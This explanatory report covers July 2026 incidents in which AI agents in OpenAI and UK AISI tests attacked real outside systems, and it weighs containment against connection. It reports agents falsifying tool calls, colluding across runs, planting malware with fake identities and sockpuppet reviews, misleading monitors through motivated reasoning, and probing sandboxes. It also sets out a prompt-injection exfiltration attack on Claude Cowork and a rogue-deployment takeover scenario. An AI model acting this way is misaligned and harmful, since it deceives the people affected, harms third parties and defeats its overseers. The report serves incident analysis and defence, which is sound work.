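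The investigators' access to transcripts improved over three visits. For the first two, OpenAI gave them about 285 selected transcripts. To test how complete the selection was, they took 100 random messages from the board and searched the selection for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could match only three to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

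For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time, METR could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection, though a few of the matches were only likely. On this visit, the investigators also learned that agents had successfully falsified tool calls, one of the most important findings about the records. The report would have missed it if the investigation had ended a week earlier.

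Even the larger collection captured only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, partly because containers sometimes reset and wiped recent entries. The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so the investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off.

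OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It accepted no payment apart from the free credits. It acknowledges that in some drafting decisions it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator who needs a company's permission for access has some reason to stay on good terms with that company.

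### Replaying the attack through a production monitor

OpenAI later tested whether Auto-review, one of its production safeguards, would have caught the attack. Auto-review is an option in Codex that has a second model examine tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. It can block a call or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

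This suggests that the calls contained enough evidence for a monitor to act on at the time. It is weaker evidence of how the monitor would perform in practice, because OpenAI does not give the number of runs or a false alarm rate. Replaying a recorded run also cannot show what the agents would have tried after a refusal. Hundreds of persistent agents were sharing what they learned, so one missed call could have let all of them continue.

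### Open internet access at AISI

UK AISI had given its agents internet access, so they did not have to find a way online. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for agents to attack. Between July 25 and 28, it ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' cybersecurity classifiers switched off. It wanted to measure what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker.

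Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and none broke out. However, the virtual machines did not restrict what the agents did on the internet. Willison found the lack of network restrictions the most surprising part of the incident and called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers from a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a public project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

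The alert came from general network monitoring, as Scientific American also reports. No one had set up monitoring of the test itself, so evidence from as early as July 25 sat unread in the transcripts. AISI had also misjudged the risk of open internet access, which it had accepted for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

### What the transcripts added at AISI

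The network alert showed that data was leaving one machine. To find out what else had happened, AISI scanned all the transcripts automatically and had experts read parts of them. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organizations, took 17 of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for terms related to its task and found a real software project that it mistook for part of the test. It submitted a change containing hidden malware and created false identities to persuade the developers to accept it, but one of them refused. A member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment, and the agent faced a public warning that it was malicious. According to SC Media, AISI considers this one of the first documented cases of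 an agent deceiving real people in this way during an evaluation.

The agent denied the accusation, then used a second account to post a supportive review. To a reader of the project's page, this would have looked like two people agreeing, but the transcript showed that one agent controlled both accounts. In its reasoning, the agent planned to wait a few minutes so that the review would look independent.

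The transcripts also showed links between separate runs. One agent had left account credentials in a public place with instructions for other agents, and later agents found and used them. A monitor that looked only at a later run would have seen an agent log in with working credentials, but not where those credentials came from.

The transcripts were less clear about whether the agent believed its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent as writing that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". But the agent still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test.

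UK AISI's follow-up in November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), found that the model had wrongly described real people as simulated, and that other models carried out the same kind of attack in similar scenarios. It describes the model's false description as motivated reasoning, which can mislead a monitor. Anthropic similarly concluded, about an earlier incident of its own, that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior because the model's false reasoning would have seemed to justify it.

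This problem differs from the one at OpenAI, where agents often wrote plainly that they were breaking the rules. A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning could catch the OpenAI agents but miss the AISI one. Checking each call's destination against a list of machines in the test would avoid this problem, because the result wouldn't depend on what the agent wrote about its targets.

AISI also had to check whether it had missed similar behavior before. By the time of iTnews' report, it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests, containing nearly four million messages. The transcripts had been available all along, but no one had searched them for this behavior.

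### Common features and the missing rate

In both incidents, network or system monitoring detected the problem, and transcripts showed what had happened. The agents did their damage through access intended for legitimate uses, either installing packages or downloading tools. They also shared information between runs that were supposed to be separate. Outsiders did much to stop them. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and a developer rejected the malicious code.

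Connection therefore made the attacks possible, and the records allowed them to be reconstructed in unusual detail. Responders had found the message board two weeks before the break-in began, so OpenAI could also have used its records to prevent it. At AISI, monitoring the transcripts in real time might have stopped the agent before it contacted anyone.

Neither incident shows how often agents do such things in ordinary use. The AISI figure of 10 runs out of 122 is about 8%, but it combines very different models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent examples.

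Some of AISI's prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that this does not fully explain the behavior, because some agents with correct instructions acted the same way. But the faulty prompts make the 8% figure even harder to apply elsewhere.

At OpenAI, tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests, and about 700 joined the attack. They recruited and helped one another, so their participation is closer to one large event than to 700 separate decisions. Far fewer might have joined in a slightly different setup without a shared place to write.

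Anthropic's tests give a very different figure, about one incident for every 47,000 runs. The company reviewed 141,006 runs that might have had internet access, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, and disclosed three incidents, according to iTnews. However, an incident can involve more than one run, and the review may have missed some incidents.

Commercial agents normally run with safeguards that these tests left out. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But commercial agents carry out far more tasks, and most of their users have no security team watching the network. Estimating how often these agents take unsanctioned actions would require searching a random sample of ordinary runs, including runs that never set off an alert.

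## Weighing visibility against the larger action surface

Whether tools make an AI system safer depends on what the tools can reach and how well people record and check the calls, which are separate decisions.

### Four arrangements

A small company could set up an assistant to deal with its bills in four ways:

| Arrangement | Possible harm | Evidence | What people can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
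| No tools | Someone follows bad advice and pays the wrong account | The conversation, but not what the reader did next | The reader can decide not to act |
| Tools inside an isolated environment | The assistant ruins its copies of the files, or reaches real systems through a gap in the isolation | Every call, and the environment's own records | Staff can shut down the environment and restore it |
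| Outside access with records and checks | The assistant pays a thief or emails out private data | Every call, and the records of the bank and mail provider | A monitor can block a call, and the bank may reverse a payment |
| Outside access with poor records | The same | The bank statement, and perhaps a complaint from the plumber | Only what someone happens to notice in time |

An assistant without tools can still cause harm when someone acts on its text. Suppose an employee asks it how to free up disk space and pastes the suggested command into a terminal. If the command deletes the company's invoices, the computer's history will show that the employee ran it. Withholding the tool doesn't prevent the deletion, and it keeps the deletion out of the assistant's call records.

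Isolating an agent limits both the damage it can do and its usefulness. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat app, the code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and cannot open files on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes both the potential damage and what Claude can accomplish there as minimal.

When agents have outside access, their tool calls need to be checked as well as recorded. AISI's July tests kept complete transcripts, but nobody was checking the calls. Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that AISI's agents did not need to escape, because they could already do more than anyone had authorized. A simple permission check would have let them through, since they had permission to use the internet, so a useful check has to compare each call with the purpose of the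 task.

### A simple model of expected harm

Let the expected harm from a system without tools be 1. Tools multiply the harm it could do by k. Overseers detect a share d of harmful acts, and they stop or reverse a share s of the acts they detect. The expected harm that remains is:

harm with tools = k × (1 − ds)

Suppose k is 10, d is 0.95 and s is 0.8. Overseers then prevent 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of the harm, so the system with tools still does 10 × 0.24 = 2.4 times as much harm as the one without, even though overseers detect 95% of harmful acts. The two systems do equal harm when ds = 1 − 1/k, which is 0.9 for a k of 10 and 0.99 for a k of 100.

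These numbers are only illustrative, and k would be very hard to measure for a real product. But changing them one at a time shows which improvements matter most:

| Case | k | d | s | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Overseers detect every harmful act | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Overseers stop every act they detect | 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Narrower access halves k | 5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
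| Reviewers read good records too late | 10 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9.05 |
| Records are poor | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9.4 |

Even perfect detection leaves twice the original harm if overseers fail to stop a fifth of what they detect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring prevents harm by triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review. Good records read too late prevent little more harm than poor ones, although they are far better for establishing what happened.

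Claude Code's auto mode is a rough real-world comparison. It blocks calls before they run, so s is close to 1, and it caught 83% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test. Under the formula, those values would offset a k of up to about 5.9. But the test was small, and a deliberate attack might be harder to catch.

The formula may also be too favorable to tools, because it applies the reduction from checking calls to all of the system's harm, including the harm it would have done through text alone. Checking calls does sometimes reduce that harm. For example, a reviewer can more easily catch a wrong closing time for the recycling center if the agent had to look it up. But a reviewer learns little from call records when an agent talks someone into a bad decision. If checking calls reduced only the harm that tools add, the total in the starting example would be 1 + 9 × 0.24 = 3.16, and no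 amount of checking could bring it below 1.

### What the model leaves out

The formula includes harm but not benefits. If the tools in the starting example provided benefits worth more than 1.4 units of harm, connecting the system would still be worthwhile. Anthropic argues that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, more is lost by not using them. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. However, the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit; Hugging Face, for example, gained nothing from OpenAI's tests.

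An average can also hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose 999 harmful acts would cost $1,000 each and one would cost $10 million. If overseers stop the 999 and miss the $10 million act, they have stopped 99.9% of the acts but prevented only 9% of the loss.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the OpenAI incident, is concerned about a catastrophe of this kind. Writing in a personal capacity in August, she compared the incident with the cheating that developers had documented six months earlier, and said it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected frontier agents would probably be able to establish a "rogue deployment" within another six months, in which they keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Such agents might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. They could eventually control the company as it gave more of its work to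 AI.

In the formula, a rogue deployment would increase k and reduce d. It would also make isolation from the internet less useful, because the agents would already be inside the company that builds their successors.

Cotra's "halfway" is a personal judgment. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But OpenAI also found that during training runs that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data with one another without permission, which suggests that the behavior was not just an accident of one test. Cotra acknowledges that the agents made little effort to hide from people, but she worries that later ones will hide better, so there may not be another warning this clear.

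The starting example also assumes that detection stays constant as systems become more capable, although Taylor and colleagues found that agents are becoming harder to monitor. If a stronger model raised k to 20 and lowered d to 0.8, the remaining harm would triple, from 2.4 to 7.2.

Finally, harm can spread from one agent to another. In a passage Willison quotes from *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green imagines personal agents influencing one another through email, Slack and shared documents, as OpenAI's agents did through the package service. Planted text could spread like a computer worm, with each agent passing it to the next. OpenAI's researchers have shown that self-replicating prompt injections are possible, though Green knew of none outside the laboratory. If one appeared, connecting twice as many agents could more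 than double the harm.

### The case for containment

Records cannot undo harm, and they can help people stop it only if someone reads them in time. In July, Anthropic searched the stored transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had got into real systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident among them, from January. The evidence of that incident had gone unread for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

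A boundary can also stop actions that a monitor has no reason to suspect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One of the steps was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A monitor that checked whether Claude was following the user's instructions would have found nothing wrong, because the user had supplied them. A rule that blocked the outgoing request would have kept the credentials from being sent, regardless of anyone's intent.

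The other main argument for containment is that a capable system may exploit any channel it has. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own API, the service through which software uses Claude. Outsiders reported the following attack to Anthropic:

1. The attacker gets a malicious file into the user's folder. It contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
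2. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions. It opens the user's other files and uploads them with the attacker's key.
3. The network filter sees that the destination is Anthropic and lets the upload through.

The files reached the attacker even though the isolation worked as designed. Anthropic now rejects requests without the session's own key. It concluded that approving an address means allowing everything the service at that address can do.

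Supporters of connection can reply that this argument also counts against containment, because isolated environments have flaws that agents can exploit. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who tested GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that an ordinary virtual machine cannot contain an agent this good at hacking. Even adding a display to the machine gives the agent more to attack.

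The possibility that a barrier will fail is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but a weak reason to remove it. If two barriers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, both will fail one time in a hundred. Independence is hard to achieve, however. OpenAI's package service was a permitted route through the isolation, so a second barrier that allowed the same route would have added little protection.

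The July incidents also did not test complete isolation, because the agents at both organizations had some route to the outside. Staff could load the necessary software in advance and then disconnect the machine, but agents could not then install anything else they needed. Many agents also need at least one connection, because the model runs on its developer's servers. The Cowork attack showed that even that connection can carry files out.

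### The case for connection

A contained system can still act through the people who read its text, as in the disk-space example. If Yudkowsky was right that a sufficiently capable system could persuade people to release it from any containment, withholding tools gives less protection than it appears to.

People who carry out an AI's commands are slow and can refuse. Copying commands by hand, they could hardly have attacked Hugging Face as quickly as the agents did, and some would probably have asked why they were attacking another company. Containment therefore seems more useful against fast, large-scale attacks than against persuasion, which may need only one reader.

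Supporters of connection also point out that isolation often fails in practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's tests had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the environment. In the incidents it reported in July, an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, so Claude did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic then reviewed its own recent tests and found no sandbox escapes, but it did find several configuration mistakes that models had used.

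People may also watch agents less closely when they trust that the agents are isolated. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal coding agents rather than agents in research tests. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. At both companies, oversight was weaker where staff expected the environment to contain the agents. But this is a reason to monitor isolated agents, which an organization can do without connecting them to anything.

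The remaining argument is that supervised use provides evidence that tests cannot. A company learns which mistakes an agent makes with real customers and mail, including mistakes nobody thought to test for. Test results can also mislead if the agent recognizes the test. AISI (2026) ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

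However, supervised use provides little evidence about rare events. If an agent completes 10,000 runs without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. A new model may behave differently, so some of the evidence stops applying with each release. When supervised use goes wrong, the consequences may also fall on people who never agreed to take part in a test, such as the developer who refused the AISI agent's malicious code.

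### Recording inside isolation

A tool call is equally easy to record whether the tool reaches a real bank or a copy of one, because the harness receives the same name and arguments and can store the result the same way. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes software that runs a model's tool calls in an isolated environment, where testers can monitor what the model does.

Researchers can observe how a model uses tools without giving it real ones. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 training tasks that allowed cheating, then tested it in scenarios based partly on the July incidents. Another language model made up the result of every tool call. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Researchers could read each step, and no real company was at risk. AISI also reports that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized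 attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

An organization can therefore get most of the visibility that tool calls provide without giving an agent outside access. The argument that calls are easier to inspect than internal computation supports having a model work through recorded calls, but it does not by itself justify connecting those calls to the internet.

Isolation removes some independent evidence, because the same organization runs the simulated bank, the agent and the log. The organization can reduce this problem by keeping the log on a machine that the agent cannot reach, but a hidden flaw in the simulation could still make a harmful action look harmless.

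Isolation can also hide an agent from a company's security staff. Businesses that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but says this is not the same as live monitoring. Designers have to add another channel to get records out.

Records of an attack can be dangerous if AI agents read them. After the February exercise, staff discussed the malicious prompt on Slack until someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up. Giving agents access to stored transcripts could similarly expose those agents to old attacks.

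For many jobs, an assistant can do most of the work in the isolated environment. The bill-paying assistant could read copies of the invoices, compare them with past payments and prepare a transfer without outside access. A separate program would send the transfer after a person had approved it or it had passed a fixed rule. The company would then need to check only one kind of outside call, instead of everything the assistant did. Isolation can also reduce the demands on people's attention. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could do more without asking.

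Checking each outside call does not work for every task. An agent that negotiates with a supplier has to read and answer new messages as they arrive, so this would mean checking most of what it does.

### Changes after July 2026

After the incidents, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened isolation and increased monitoring. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. By October 1, it could resume most of the paused testing.

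Anthropic now recommends that cybersecurity tests by default have no outside connection except to the model's API. Before a test begins, evaluators should confirm that the task is possible and have the model try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox. During the test, a monitor should read the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. Anthropic has also built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape. The classifier blocks a suspicious call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

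OpenAI's plan begins by requiring high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, with no direct or indirect internet access. Tasks that need web pages get them from a restricted service that stores copies. OpenAI is also adding tripwires and using its own models to search for weaknesses.

The plan extends the review of agents' reasoning and tool calls to training runs and tests of frontier models. OpenAI aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

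The rule about pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had found the message board and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to either show that the alert was false or stop the test. Thirty minutes is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes hours, but too slow to stop a single email containing a password, which would require a check before the tool call.

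Some of these measures delay research. In August, OpenAI stopped a large amount of research until it could move the work to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It prioritized moving safety and alignment research, which also needs models that can run code. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a policy of sandboxing models during research, then monitoring them closely once its own employees use them.

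In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Verma (2026) argues that this response is incomplete. Laboratories moved quickly to lock systems down, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. The incidents support this argument, since Anthropic did not know that its isolation had failed until it searched old transcripts. The laboratories did add monitoring as well as barriers, but more monitoring may not improve detection if models are becoming harder to monitor.

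Early detection also requires counting the right events as warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a five-level warning scale. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in deployed products, while level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The OpenAI incident is hard to place because it happened in a test but harmed another company and involved falsified records. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems. A warning system that relied mainly on incidents in deployed products could therefore react too late. AISI is working with developers on shared practices but does not intend to make them mandatory.

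There is little evidence yet of how well the new measures work. Green reports that in late September, OpenAI caught an agent in another unauthorized excursion and this time paused further training of its latest internal model. Agents were evidently still testing the limits of their environments a month after OpenAI published its plan.
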